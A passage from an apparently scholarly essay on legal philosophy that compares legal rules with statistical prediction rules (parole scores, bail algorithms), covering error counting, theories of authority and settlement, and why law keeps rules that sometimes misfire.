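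Two cases are too few to give an error rate, so consider again a hundred arrivals at the gate. Suppose that 60 are noisy cars, 6 are silent electric cars, one is the ambulance, 4 are people with loud radios, and 29 are people walking quietly. The ban turns away the 67 vehicles and admits everyone else. A second attendant ignores the ban and judges noise perfectly, so he turns away the noisy cars, the ambulance and the people with radios, and admits the electric cars and the walkers. Suppose also that, all things considered, the ambulance should be let in and the loud radios should be kept out.

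| Yardstick | Errors made by the ban | Errors made by the perfect judge of noise |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's terms | 0 | 10 |
| Background justification (quiet) | 10 | 0 |
| All things considered, if electric cars are harmless | 11 | 1 |
| All things considered, if electric cars endanger children | 5 | 7 |

The last two rows could represent two neighbors who disagree only about whether cars that children cannot hear put them at risk. That disagreement alone changes which method makes fewer mistakes. Schauer compares rules with fallible officials by measuring both against the rule's background justification. His comparison is sound on that basis, but someone who uses a different standard may find that the other method makes fewer mistakes over the same hundred arrivals.

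We can count how often a rule changes the result without choosing a yardstick for error. Schauer suggests measuring how much a rule constrains people by the share of its results that differ from what they would have decided without it. By this measure, "Do not eat bats" constrains hardly anyone, though it is very specific. In the park, the ban and the judge of noise give different results for ten arrivals in a hundred, the six electric cars and the four radios. That figure is the same whichever yardstick we adopt, so we can't use it to determine which of them was mistaken. The bail researchers could go further because they had evidence about which defendants missed court or faced new arrests.

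### How far the yardsticks can be kept apart

In *Another Ride on Vehicles in the Park*, the legal scholar Brian Tamanaha doubts that the meaning of a rule's words is as independent of its purpose as Schauer supposes. He argues that purpose affects what readers take to be the core meaning of the ban, often without their noticing. For example, most people would not count a baby carriage as a vehicle under this rule, and that may be because they have assumed what the rule is for. If so, some decisions that seem correct by the rule's terms alone also depend on an assumed purpose. This blurs the boundary between words and purpose, but the two still clearly conflict in plenty of cases, such as that of the sleeping passenger.

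Some rules have terms too indefinite to judge a result by. Schauer's examples include a law that requires a driver's speed to be "reasonable" and "prudent", and one that requires custody decisions to serve a child's best interests. Unless earlier decisions have given such words a more definite meaning, applying the rule is mostly a matter of deciding what would be best, so one cannot ask separately whether the result was right by the rule's terms and whether it was right all things considered.

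It is also unclear whether the loud radios are errors of the ban. They are if the ban is judged by whether it secures quiet, since it fails to keep them out. But if the town council knew about radios and chose not to ban them, admitting them was part of its decision. Schauer raises this doubt about under-inclusive rules in general, asking how strongly we should presume that legislators meant to exclude whatever they did not include. He adds that an official who extends a rule to new cases usually seems to claim more power than one who declines to apply it. A restaurant that admits a guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" sign appears to take a smaller liberty than one that uses the sign to keep out pigs. Counting over-inclusion and under-inclusion as the same kind of error assumes that these differences do not matter.

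### Choosing a purpose

The park example is artificially simple because it gives the ban a single purpose. A real park code, that of the Town of Brighton (1981), has several. It regulates motor vehicles, opening hours and various activities to preserve peace and good order and to contribute to the safety and enjoyment of park users. A silent car driven fast along a footpath would leave the park quiet but make it much less safe. Anyone counting the errors of a vehicle rule under such a code must decide how much each purpose matters, because the code's statement of purposes doesn't include any weights.

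Drafters can bring a rule's terms closer to one of its purposes. A United States federal park regulation, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, prohibits running motor vehicles, radios or musical instruments at more than 60 decibels, measured at 50 feet. That limit would allow the silent car and prohibit the loud radio, so it makes fewer errors if the purpose is quiet. The limit alone would also prohibit the ambulance. For noise below the limit, officials must consider whether it is unreasonable, given factors such as the purpose of the person's conduct, the time of day and the effect on other visitors. This brings the broader considerations into the rule's terms. The drawback is that two rangers can hear the same trumpet and reach different conclusions, even though both apply the regulation as written.

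Even a single purpose can be read at more than one level, because, as Schauer points out, the justification behind a rule usually serves a deeper one. A town might want quiet because it makes the park pleasant. A brass band on a summer evening would then defeat the ban's immediate purpose but serve the deeper one, and someone has to decide which purpose to use in judging whether the rule erred. They also have to choose between the purpose a reasonable reader would see in the rule and the intentions of its drafters, which Schauer warns can be very different.

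Legislators often have conflicting intentions. Imagine that some members of the council want to ban everything noisy, some care only about children's safety, and the rest would prefer no ban. They settle on a ban on vehicles that still allows radios. No group's purpose explains the whole rule. If an official later turns away someone with a radio "to carry out the purpose of quiet," he gives one group something it tried and failed to get.

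The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more general form of the problem in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People often agree on a rule or a result while disagreeing about the theory that would justify it, or without having one. For example, they may agree that the law should protect endangered species, some because they believe humans have duties to nature, others because they worry about the stability of ecosystems, and others because they hope obscure species will supply useful medicines. Sunstein sees this as one of law's strengths because it lets people who disagree deeply live under common rules.

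Misfires are also hard to count when legislators support the same law for different reasons. Suppose a species law stops the construction of a hospital because a rare beetle lives on the site, and biologists show that the beetle is medically useless and ecologically unimportant. A legislator who voted for the law to protect sources of medicine would see no reason to apply it here, while one who believes in duties to nature would see this as exactly the kind of case it was meant to cover. An official who declares a misfire has to side with one of them, which reopens a dispute they had been able to avoid by agreeing on the law. That choice is moral and political, so more information about the beetle cannot settle it.

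Legislators who supported the law for different reasons would still agree on some errors. All of them would call it a mistake if officials stopped the hospital because of a dead beetle in a display cabinet. But counting only the results that are wrong under every purpose of the law would miss most of the results people dispute.

### Value choices in prediction targets

Prediction rules also involve such choices. Somebody has to choose the criterion, and the choice often depends on what is in the records. Researchers studying reoffending usually count arrests, because there is no complete record of crimes. They then count a burglar who is never caught as a success and a man arrested by mistake as a failure. If the police watch one neighborhood more closely than another, a formula that predicts arrests will partly predict where the police go, even if it forecasts arrests better than every expert.

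The difficulty dates back to the earliest research. Recht describes the target of Burgess's parole study both as new crime and as violation of parole. A parolee who moves house without permission may have violated parole without committing a crime, so the choice of target affects who counts as a failure. Recht also reports that Burgess was arguing for a more liberal parole system and thought his method would be fairer and less political than the existing one.

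The scoring involves further choices. In Recht's derivation, the penalty for a miss can represent the harm from a wrong decision, so people who disagree about that harm may reasonably prefer different formulas, even with the same data.

Economists took up the problem of omitted aims when they began to compare judges with machine learning. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that an algorithm making bail decisions in New York City could cut pretrial misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. They also warned of "omitted-payoff bias," in which judges may look like bad forecasters when they are actually pursuing an aim other than the outcome the algorithm predicts.

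They responded by checking whether the gains came with more violent crime or greater racial disparity in jail, and found that the algorithm could reduce both. If a method does better by every standard the parties care about, they don't have to agree on which standard matters most. The later bail study by Angelova and colleagues avoided the problem by using a city where the law allowed judges only one aim. Neither solution is always available, because researchers can test only for aims they have thought of and can measure, and few laws give a decision-maker one observable aim.

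In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues objected to the whole practice of basing decisions about individuals on such forecasts. They argued that the outcome a model predicts often differs from what the institution wants to achieve. They also argued, in a passage that Recht quotes, that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does nothing to "help us discover better interventions." For example, a defendant may be likely to miss court because he has no way of getting there. An accurate forecast gives the judge a reason to jail him, when a bus ticket might have worked as well. Here, too, the formula can predict its criterion correctly while people disagree about whether the criterion was a good one.

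### Degree or kind?

The need to choose a standard for counting errors therefore does not by itself separate legal rules from prediction rules. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* treats statistical inference and general rules as versions of the same problem of deciding about every member of a class based on a trait that is linked to the class but that some members lack. When an insurer charges all teenage boys more, or a town bans all pit bulls, someone has to decide which trait matters before anyone can measure how often the generalization fails. If the town wanted only to prevent serious bites, and said so, researchers could count the ban's errors much as they count those of a parole score.

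When error is measured against a rule's purpose, or against what is best all things considered, statistical and legal rules therefore differ only in degree, though the difference can be large. A parole score typically has one criterion, which researchers can observe within a few years. A minimum driving age has several aims, including safety, which is at least partly measurable. People may disagree about what a law on endangered species was meant to achieve. A careful researcher also chooses the criterion before comparing the forecasts, while a person who claims that a legal rule has misfired has usually seen the result, disliked it, and then looked for a purpose that the rule fails to serve.

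Judging a legal rule by its own terms is a different kind of test. If a clerk adds up a parole score correctly but the forecast turns out wrong, nobody would call the prediction a success. But when an officer tickets a driver who was doing sixty, one ordinary meaning of "she got it right" is that she applied the rule correctly. Her supervisor, the court and perhaps even the driver will accept that meaning. Someone who says that a legal rule is wrong in ten cases out of a hundred has already decided to judge it by something other than its terms. There may be good reasons to do so, but they have to come from a view about what legal rules are for, which the prediction studies do not supply.

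## Does a legal rule predict the right answer or settle it?

In a country with no rule about which side to drive on, the safer side for a driver depends on where everyone else drives. If a share p of the other drivers keep left, a fraction 1 − p of the oncoming cars will be in her path when she keeps left, and a fraction p when she keeps right. Left is therefore safer when p is above one half, and right is safer when it is below. If people choose at random, p is one half and neither side is safer.

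Now the government orders everyone to drive on the left. Most drivers hear the order and expect others to follow it, so p rises to nearly 1 and she should keep left. Neither side was correct before the order, so the government was not predicting the correct side. If it had ordered everyone to drive on the right, she should now keep right.

A directive can therefore give someone a reason to act in two ways. It can be good evidence of what she ought to do anyway, or issuing it can change what she ought to do. A parole score is useful only as evidence. If legal rules are useful in the same way, we can learn a good deal from the research on prediction about when to follow them. But it makes little sense to ask how accurate legal rules are if they work like the order to keep left.

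### Advice and commands

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd illustrates the difference with an umbrella in *Challenging Authority* (1991). When a reliable adviser recommends taking one, the reasons for taking it are still that it will rain and that rain makes people wet. The advice is evidence that those reasons apply but does not add to them, just as a forecast is evidence of rain but does not change the chance of rain. Hurd calls such an adviser a theoretical authority. A mother who orders her son to take his umbrella means "because I told you to" to be reason enough, and does not expect him to weigh it against his dislike of umbrellas. Hurd calls this practical authority.

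One way to tell whether a directive predicts the right answer or settles it is to ask what would have followed if the directive had been the opposite. The philosopher Joseph Raz calls a reason content-independent if it comes from the fact that someone in authority has spoken, so that the same person could have given a reason to do the opposite. An order to keep left gives drivers such a reason, because an order to keep right would have given them a reason to keep right. A doctor's advice doesn't give a reason of this kind, because a doctor who mistakenly recommends twice the proper dose has not made the double dose good for the patient.

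Rosen (2014), in *Two Logics of Authority*, points to another difference, in whether people still have a reason to comply after they discover a mistake. A patient who learns that the doctor misread the chart no longer has a reason to take the advice. But members of a club who have agreed to abide by a majority vote still have some reason to respect the result, even if they are sure the majority chose badly. Rosen adds that most real authorities rely on both kinds of reason.

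An official can treat a rule as entrenched, in Schauer's sense, without having either kind of reason. Moore (1991) points out in *Three Concepts of Rules* that Schauer describes how people reason with rules, and that this leaves open whether the rules really give them reasons. To show that the official is right to refuse the careful fifteen-year-old, we would need to know what the age limit gives the official a reason to do, and why.

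### The settlement function

In *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (1997), Alexander and Schauer defended the Supreme Court's controversial claim in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) that its interpretations of the Constitution bind all other officials, including those who think the interpretations are wrong. They based their defense on a view of what law is for. As they restated it in *Defending Judicial Supremacy* (2000), a central moral function of law is "to settle what ought to be done".

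To settle a practical dispute is to end it with an authoritative decision that people then act on without reopening it. Two citizens may disagree about whether a president should serve as many terms as voters will allow, or whether civil cases should have juries. The Constitution gives them an answer they can both act on while they still disagree. If each official could disregard a constitutional ruling he thought mistaken, the ruling would no longer settle anything for the officials who disagreed with it, who most need a settlement. Alexander and Schauer quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that in most matters it is more important for a rule of law to be settled "than that it be settled right".

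People can obey a legal rule and still argue against it. Alexander and Schauer observe that someone can drive at 55 miles an hour while loudly condemning every speed limit below 70.

Before the order to keep left, neither side of the road was correct, so choosing one sacrificed nothing. Presidential terms are different, because people who argue about them usually think one answer is better, and some of them may be right. If the Constitution adopts the worse answer, that answer is still worse, but people have a reason to act on it anyway. That reason is stronger when a continuing dispute would do more harm, and it weakens as the gap between the options widens.

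Some critics, including the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet, think Alexander and Schauer value settlement too highly, because public argument about what the Constitution means is good in itself. Alexander and Schauer reply that Britain and New Zealand have lively debates about such subjects without a single written constitution. They also retract their earlier description of the inquiry as non-empirical, and accept that a choice between institutions should consider evidence of how people behave under them.

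Accuracy also matters in their theory. They write that the content-independent reasons for following rules typically depend on a balance of errors over time. One compares the errors people make when they treat a settlement as conclusive with the errors they make when they act on their own judgment in each case. This closely resembles Meehl's comparison of formulas with clinicians. The main difference is that a theory of settlement must also count as errors the collisions and deadlocks that occur when sensible people act on different answers.

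### Laws as plans

The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro proposed a related theory in his book *Legality* (2011). *What Can Plans Do for Legal Theory?*, a chapter in a collection about the theory, quotes its central claim that "legal activity is a form of social planning". On this view, legal rules are plans that apply to whole classes of people and situations.

Suppose some friends have agreed to meet at a certain restaurant at seven. Each had a favorite place, and several of these would have been fine. After they agree, one of them books a table and another hires a babysitter. The plan saves them from deliberating again and lets each of them rely on the others. It would be useless if everybody started to wonder at half past six whether the restaurant was the best choice, even if some of their doubts were sound.

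A large community has the same need but cannot meet it by talking things over. Its members disagree about morality, and many of the questions they face are complicated or have no uniquely correct answer, so it needs institutions as well as rules. Schauer (2010) explains in *The Best Laid Plans*, a review of Shapiro's book, that someone has to determine who makes, changes and interprets the rules. According to a discussion of the book in Law & Liberty, Shapiro objects that if judges interpreted law in the light of moral principle, as Ronald Dworkin wanted, they would unsettle the matters that the founders' plan was supposed to settle.

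The friends agreed to their plan, but most citizens never agreed to the statutes that govern them, so it is unclear why other people's plans should give them reasons to act. Farrell (2011), in *On the Value of Jurisprudence*, suggests that Shapiro's theory may do no better than earlier ones in explaining why law binds. Schauer thinks Shapiro neglects force, since law often makes people do things they would rather not and can fine or jail them if they refuse. Penalties give people a reason to comply even with a plan they think is foolish. They also help make a settlement reliable, because a driver who knows that the police will stop anyone on the wrong side of the road can be more confident about where the other cars will be.

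### Raz's test of authority

Raz proposed a test of legitimate authority, which he calls the normal justification thesis, that covers both kinds of reason. Under this test, an authority is normally legitimate for a person if he is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Perry (1989) quotes Raz's formulation and explains the surrounding theory in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*.

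Perry describes two ways an authority can pass the test. It may know better than the individual what he ought to do, or it may be better able to achieve something he has reason to want but cannot bring about by himself, such as coordination with other people. A patient with no medical training who follows an official limit on a drug will probably protect her health better than if she chose a dose by instinct, because the limit reflects a fact about the drug. A driver who follows a law to keep left will avoid more collisions than one who guesses where the others will go, because other people are following the same rule.

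The expertise half of Raz's test closely resembles the comparison in the prediction studies, where both methods predict the same outcome. The coordination half differs because the rule helps to determine the right answer. A legal rule can therefore pass the test without being accurate about anything, so showing that it passes does not show that it resembles a parole score.

Raz also thinks a person should let a directive that passes his test replace the reasons it reflects, not add it to them. Otherwise the person counts those reasons twice, once directly and once through the directive. Raz calls such a directive an exclusionary reason, because it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. His example is a soldier who thinks an order is unjustified but believes he may not act on his own view of its merits, though he is free to form one.

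On this account, authority varies with the person and the rule. A pharmacologist may have less reason than her patients to defer to a rule about dosage, but she has as much reason as they do to follow a rule about driving on the left. Raz accepts that most governments have less authority over most people than they claim.

### Legal rules as evidence

The philosopher Donald Regan agrees with much of this but rejects the idea that a directive matters in its own right. In *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of “Obey”* (1990), he distinguishes intrinsic reasons, facts that matter in themselves, from indicative reasons, facts that show other reasons exist. He uses "indicator-rule" for a special use people can make of unusually reliable indicative reasons. Someone who treats a legal rule as an indicator-rule follows it because it is a dependable sign of what she ought to do, much as a careful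 clinician might follow a formula.

Hurd reaches a similar position with a more radical argument. She starts from the principle that a rational person acts on the balance of reasons as that person sees it. A practical authority claims that its commands can require someone to act against that balance, so obedience would be irrational. Raz answers that a person may comply with the balance of reasons more closely by not acting on her own estimate of it. Perry thinks this answer succeeds, but Hurd rejects it and then considers whether a law might at least give citizens one additional reason to comply, as a friend's request does.

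She rejects each of the usual sources of such a reason. Few citizens have consented to obey, and voting or living in a country does not amount to consent. She thinks a fair democratic procedure doesn't supply the reason either, because a rational person would value taking part in one only if it led to better results. That leaves the law as evidence. If a legislature requires contracts to be in writing, its decision is a sign that there were already good reasons to write them down, such as preventing fraud and keeping a clear record of what the parties meant.

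This view respects law more than it may seem to. A legislature can have more time than a citizen, better means of finding facts, and a chance to debate how one decision will affect others. A citizen can recognize these advantages without sharing them, just as someone can know what good research requires without being able to do it. If a majority is more likely than she is to be right about what morality requires, its laws deserve her serious attention, and she should follow them unless she has reason to think otherwise. Hurd admits she has not shown that majorities are right more often.

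Hass, in *The Opaqueness of Rules* (2021), defends a more recent version of the view, holding that legal rules can be reasons only as restatements of non-legal reasons that people already have. Hass also explains that a rule's existence is informative because whoever made the rule chose it over the alternatives and so must have thought it better in some way. How much weight others should give this depends on how good the rule-maker's judgment is.

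If these writers are right, a legal rule is like a prediction rule. Its answer can be right or wrong, we have reason to defer to it because it is reliable, and that reason weakens if we have good independent evidence that it is wrong. The analogy would then need no special defense against the objection that law exists to settle questions.

These writers disagree about whether to add other evidence to a reliable rule, and there is a matching dispute in the prediction research. On an account that Hurd bases on Regan's indicator rules, a lawyer's advice that two witnesses must sign a will sums up what the client could learn from law books or friends. The client can use the advice in place of that other evidence, but if she added them together she would count the same evidence twice. Hurd thinks the client may add them, just as we may treat both a thermometer reading and the ice on a lake as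 evidence of cold, even though the cold caused both. Hurd is right that we may look at both, but the second piece of evidence should count for little if whoever supplied the first had already taken it into account. Clinicians who add their own impressions to a formula face this problem, and the record of their overrides suggests that people handle it badly. That record is a reason to prefer Regan's way of using a reliable rule, even for someone who agrees with Hurd about why the rule matters.

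Larry Alexander, who later co-wrote the settlement argument, raised a difficulty for the evidential view. He agreed with Hurd that law has at most theoretical authority. But if everyone knew this, people would sometimes disagree with the law and act on their own views, and their mistakes might be worse than the law's. Society would then have a reason to demand compliance, and even to punish people who were right to disobey. Hurd answers that this concerns how the law should guide people, not what authority it has. Her answer has the uncomfortable consequence that a judge may have good reason to fine a driver who had good reason to break the rule.

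Regan concedes that when people need to coordinate, a directive may be "more than a mere indicator of other facts", because it can cause new facts to exist. When a government tells everyone to keep left, it makes the left the obvious choice. Regan still holds that the directive matters only because of this effect. Raz had admitted that people may ignore an official attempt at coordination that fails to catch on, and Regan takes this as support for his view. If a government orders drivers to keep left but nearly all of them stay on the right, a driver who obeys endangers everyone.

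Whether the reason lies in the order or in its effects matters little for the comparison with prediction rules. There was no correct side before the order, so we cannot treat the order as a forecast of the correct side.

### A deadline, a dosage and a ban

Suppose a country requires people to pay income tax by January 31. Nobody had a duty to pay by that date before the law existed. Some dates would have been bad choices, such as January 2, when many people would not yet have their records. The officials who chose January 31 may have known things about payrolls and banking that most taxpayers do not, so the date is weak evidence that people can manage to pay by then. But February 10 might have worked equally well. Even if so, the deadline is not an error, and a taxpayer cannot justify paying late by arguing that her date is as good as the government's. Because the law set a date, the tax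 office has hired staff to handle payments in January and her neighbors have paid on time, and both facts give her reason to comply.

A regulation that limits a drug to 40 milligrams a day is mostly evidence of what dose is safe. The drug was already harmful above some dose, and a regulator who wrote 400 by mistake would not have made 400 safe. Researchers can also count what happens to patients at different doses, so the regulation can be checked against a criterion much like a prediction rule's. A doctor who learns that the agency misread its trials loses much of her reason to rely on the limit. She may still have some reason to follow it until the agency corrects it. If manufacturers make tablets to suit the limit and nurses use it to spot prescription errors, an unusual dose carries risks unrelated to the drug's chemistry.

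Torture was wrong before any legislature banned it, and repealing the ban would not make it right. This fits well with Hurd's view that laws are guides to moral obligations that exist without them. It fits less well with the settlement view, because a law permitting torture would also settle the matter, yet it would give an interrogator no good reason to torture anyone, or at most a reason easily outweighed by the wrong done to the victim. Brandeis wrote only of "most matters", however, and torture is presumably an exception.

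Yet few people need a statute as evidence that torture is wrong, because they are more certain of that than of the legislature's reliability. The ban is most useful as evidence to an interrogator who has persuaded himself that his prisoner is an exception, because it records the judgment of people who considered the question without his fear or anger. The ban also settles some borderline questions. If a statute limits how long guards may keep a prisoner awake, the exact number of hours is partly a matter of choice, and a guard who thinks another number is equally defensible has no good reason to use that number instead.

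The ban also shows that the evidential view can be true even if a legal rule is not much like a parole score. The ban can be right or wrong, but no later event reveals which. With the drug limit, we can compare the regulator's record with a doctor's, but nobody can compile such a record for a legislature's moral judgments without first deciding which of them were correct. Hurd tries to address this by judging the legislature on its motives and resources instead of its results. That is a reasonable way to choose an adviser, but Meehl's point was that psychiatrists' training and access to the patient did not show how well they predicted.

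### Rules that change the conduct they govern

People adapt to legal rules, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the weather. Once most drivers keep left, car makers put the steering wheel on the right, engineers design junctions for left-hand traffic, and children learn to look right first when crossing. Each of these adjustments makes driving on the right more difficult or dangerous. The choice of side was arbitrary at first, but the reasons to follow the rule grow stronger as more people follow it.

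Hurd describes the same effect for promises. In her view, a promise is a kind of prediction of what the promisor will do. If others rely on it and would suffer if it proved false, their reliance gives the promisor a new reason to keep it. Hurd applies this to citizens who rely on one another to obey the law. Their reliance gives each of them an ordinary reason to obey, and people should still disobey if the law is bad enough to outweigh the harm to those who relied on them.

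The earlier count of overrides, in which k overrides with r of them right changed the total by 2r − k, left this kind of harm out. Now suppose that an official makes k departures from a legal rule, and that r of them give a better result in the case at hand while the rest give a worse one. Suppose also that each departure disturbs other people's arrangements at a cost c, where c = 1 is as bad as losing one correct result. The net change is

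2r − k − ck

This is positive only if r/k is greater than (1 + c)/2. If c is 0.2, the official has to be right in more than 60% of her departures. If c is 1 or more, she cannot improve the result even by being right every time.

The size of c varies a great deal from rule to rule. Other people lose little if an official lets a careful fifteen-year-old drive, unless the news spreads and applicants stop taking the age limit seriously. A court that ignores a rule about registering land could ruin a buyer who had checked the register and paid for a house. For some rules c may be negative, because people have adapted to a bad rule at great expense and would be glad to see officials abandon it. So the effects of reliance usually favor deference, but how much depends on the rule.

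Prediction rules can also change behavior, as the algorithm in Albright's bail study did. If wine merchants learned that buyers trusted the formula for Bordeaux, they might set their prices by it, and the formula would then seem more accurate. A published forecast of crime in a neighborhood could seem less accurate if the police sent more officers there in response.

A forecaster can allow for such reactions. If a published forecast p leads to an actual rate f(p), the forecast is accurate when p = f(p). But more than one value of p may satisfy this equation. Suppose the government of the country with the new roads publishes a forecast of how many drivers will keep left, and every driver believes it and chooses the safer side. Forecasts of 100% and 0% would both come true, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose one over the other.

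## Why does the law keep rules that it knows will sometimes give bad results?

Judges sometimes enforce a rule while making clear that they dislike the result. In 1889 New York's highest court refused to let a man inherit from someone he had killed, but Schauer points out that this was long the minority view. Many courts let killers inherit where no statute forbade it, although the judges knew the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong. Other judges kept old rules that shielded certain defendants from lawsuits, because they thought only a legislature could abolish them.

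People who build prediction rules also accept some errors, but only because they do not know how to remove them or because doing so would take too much time or money. If one more question on a parole form would prevent half of the wrong forecasts, and a clerk could answer it in seconds, the builders would have no reason to leave it out. Lawmakers and judges may see that a rule gives a bad result, know what wording would fix it, and still have reasons to keep the rule as it is.

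### The sum of errors

The law keeps such rules partly because letting officials depart from them can lead to more errors. Suppose officials apply a legal rule to 1,000 cases and it gives a bad result in 100 of them, by a standard everyone accepts. The officials are then allowed to depart from the rule whenever they think its result is bad. They correct 60 of the 100 bad results, but they also depart from the rule in 90 cases where it would have given a good result. Errors rise from 100 to 130, made up of the 40 bad results they missed and the 90 mistaken departures.

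These officials are not especially bad at their job. They catch most of the misfires, and they go wrong in only a tenth of the other cases. But there are 900 other cases, and a tenth of 900 is more than 60. In general, if a rule misfires in a share m of cases, and officials depart from it in a share d of the misfires and a share a of the rest, departures reduce the number of errors only when

d × m > a × (1 − m)

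With m at 0.1, d has to be more than nine times a. The same officials would do much better with a worse rule:

| | Rule that misfires in 100 of 1,000 cases | Rule that misfires in 300 of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if officials always follow the rule | 100 | 300 |
| Misfires they cure by departing | 60 | 180 |
| Mistaken departures | 90 | 70 |
| Errors if they may depart | 130 | 190 |

The result of letting officials depart from a rule depends on how often the rule is wrong and how good the officials' judgment is, as it does when people override a formula.

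Sherwin (1999), in *Legal Rules and Social Reform*, argues that a lawmaker has reason to issue what she calls a "serious" rule, one that people are to follow in every case, if the errors it prevents add up to more than the errors it produces. Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, applies the same reasoning to exceptions. A sound exception may still do harm if people who try to apply it will get it wrong more often than right.

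An authority may get better results overall from a rule that it knows to be imperfect than from one that lets people judge when to follow it. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* (Alexander and Sherwin 1994) uses the example of a rule that drivers must stop at intersections. Stopping is pointless when nothing is coming, but an exception for clear roads would leave drivers to judge when it applies. They may not know how much traffic a crossing carries, and they may give too much weight to their own hurry. Some will also be unwilling to stop unless they can count on others to do the same.

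If people are too fallible to apply an exception, they may also be too fallible to write a good rule. Alexander answers that rule-makers probably have more expertise, or better conditions for deciding. That is easier to believe of a traffic engineer with ten years of accident figures than of a legislature that passes a law in the week after a scandal, so the sum-of-errors argument is stronger for some rules than for others.

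Michael Moore objects that a judge should not be the instrument of an immoral result. Schauer replies that judges decide many cases, and asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. He says that someone who sees one injustice and concludes that judges should be free to revise the rule is like a gambler who throws a double six and concludes that twelve is a more likely total than seven. This is a good reply to anyone who wants as few immoral results as possible, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that each judge answers for what she does herself, however many immoral results there are overall.

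### The cost of deciding

Suppose the town could reduce the 100 errors to 70 by holding a careful hearing in every case. Nobody knows beforehand which cases the rule will get wrong, so the town would have to hold 1,000 hearings to prevent 30 errors, or about 33 hearings per error prevented. That would be absurd for parking fines but might be worthwhile for prison sentences.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, call this kind of choice a second-order decision, meaning the choice of a strategy for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them easier. Such strategies include flipping a coin, delegating to a trusted friend, and adopting a rule. They differ in how much work they require, who does it and when, and what mistakes follow. Flipping a coin takes almost no work but may be unfair. Delegating moves the work to someone else. A rule takes a good deal of thought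 in advance and very little afterward.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit say that rules "produce many mistakes", because a rule does not let anyone argue that a particular case is different. A speed limit applies to an unusually safe driver who is rushing a friend to the hospital. A ban on dogs in restaurants keeps out a police officer's bomb-sniffing German shepherd. People can soften a rule into a presumption, which a strong enough reason can override, hoping to make fewer mistakes without having to think hard about every case. The 1,000-case example shows how this can fail, because the people who judge which reasons are strong enough also make mistakes.

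These reasons apply to formulas as well as legal rules. A clinic could forbid its staff to override a formula because their overrides would do more harm than good and take up time. The reasons also don't fully explain why judges let killers inherit. A court could easily apply an exception for heirs convicted of murdering the deceased, since it can look up the conviction, so judges who refused to make that exception needed some other reason.

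### Reasons other than accuracy

One such reason is notice. A formula can predict well even if the people it describes have never heard of it, but people can obey a legal rule only if they can find out beforehand what it requires. If the limit is 55 and an officer may also ticket a driver at 50 because she thinks the road looks dangerous, drivers have to guess what she will think. Notice matters most when an official departs from the rule to impose a penalty, since a driver who is let off at 60 isn't harmed by the lack of warning. In a private lawsuit, though, sparing one party usually disappoints the other, who may have planned around the rule. Sherwin adds that a legal system depends on a habit of obedience, which may weaken if the law upsets too many private expectations.

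Equal treatment is another reason. If one licensing officer accepts a careful fifteen-year-old and a colleague refuses another who drives just as well, the second applicant has a grievance that the age limit would have prevented. But the equality a rule secures is limited, because the age limit treats careful and reckless fifteen-year-olds alike. Someone who thinks care is what matters will say the limit ignores a relevant difference between them.

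Schauer thinks lawyers often overstate the value of certainty and predictability, and he puts more weight on the allocation of power. In his example, a statute forbids the police to conduct electronic surveillance without a court order, except in emergencies involving national security or organized crime. An officer has a suspect who fits neither exception but is very likely to commit dangerous crimes. She considers the value of the rule, the risk of abuse and the effect on later cases, and reasonably concludes that it is best to listen in. Schauer assumes she could be right but is still reluctant to let her decide, because adding an exception would revise the rule, which is someone else's job.

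Schauer says the same of Congress, which may not revise the Constitution even where its version would be better. On this view, rules matter because different people do different jobs. If nobody had to respect decisions assigned to someone else, the last person to handle a matter, such as the patrol officer or the juror, would have the final say on everything. Schauer leaves room for judges to revise rules, since legislatures can be slow and a society may want judges to save it from results too unjust or silly to tolerate. He denies only that this is obviously a job for judges in every country and period.

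The argument has no real counterpart in prediction. A psychologist who ignores a formula may be making a mistake, but she does not wrong the statistician who built it, because he has no right to decide what she believes about her patient. If her employer orders her to use the formula, she may wrong the employer by ignoring it, but the wrong lies in disobeying the order and would be the same if she had been told to toss a coin.

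### When the lawmaker wants obedience and the driver has reason to disobey

Suppose a driver taking a sick friend to the hospital at three in the morning comes to a stop sign and can see that both roads are empty for half a mile. The lawmaker left out an exception for clear roads because too many drivers would misuse it. Her trip doesn't make that decision wrong, but she still has good reason to drive on without stopping.

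Alexander calls this conflict "the gap" between what people have reason to do, all things considered, and what they have reason to make their rules require. Schauer calls it the "asymmetry of authority". It can be rational for the driver to do what she thinks best and equally rational for the lawmaker to stop her. Alexander concludes that it may be right to "punish ourselves for breaking morally good rules for morally good reasons."

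Writing the driver's reasoning into the rule will not remove the conflict. Drivers would then have to stop unless the reasons for stopping, including the value of having the rule, were outweighed. As Alexander points out, such a rule gives almost no guidance, because each driver must again rely on her own judgment, which the lawmaker wanted to avoid.

A presumption in favor of the rule makes the gap smaller. Suppose people must obey the rule unless the reasons for breaking it are stronger by at least 10 units, on a scale that already counts any damage to the rule. The driver may go if her reasons for going are stronger by 15, but she must stop if they are stronger by only 4, even though the balance of reasons favors going. Alexander concludes that a gap remains wherever the margin is above zero and below 10.

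A large enough fine gives almost anyone a reason not to break a rule. But Schauer thinks most societies would find it hard to punish a person whose violation turned out for the best. He suggests punishing only violations that turn out to be mistaken, and punishing them very severely, so that people break a rule only when they are nearly certain they are right to. Alexander objects that this may still encourage too many violations by people who wrongly think they are justified, or who hope to persuade officials that they were. It would also harshly punish people who made an honest mistake.

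Officials could instead announce a strict rule and quietly decline to punish those who break it for good reasons. This works only while people do not find out, and it requires a government to mislead its citizens about the law. Sherwin expects neither sanctions nor deception to be fully effective, which is why she emphasizes habit so heavily.

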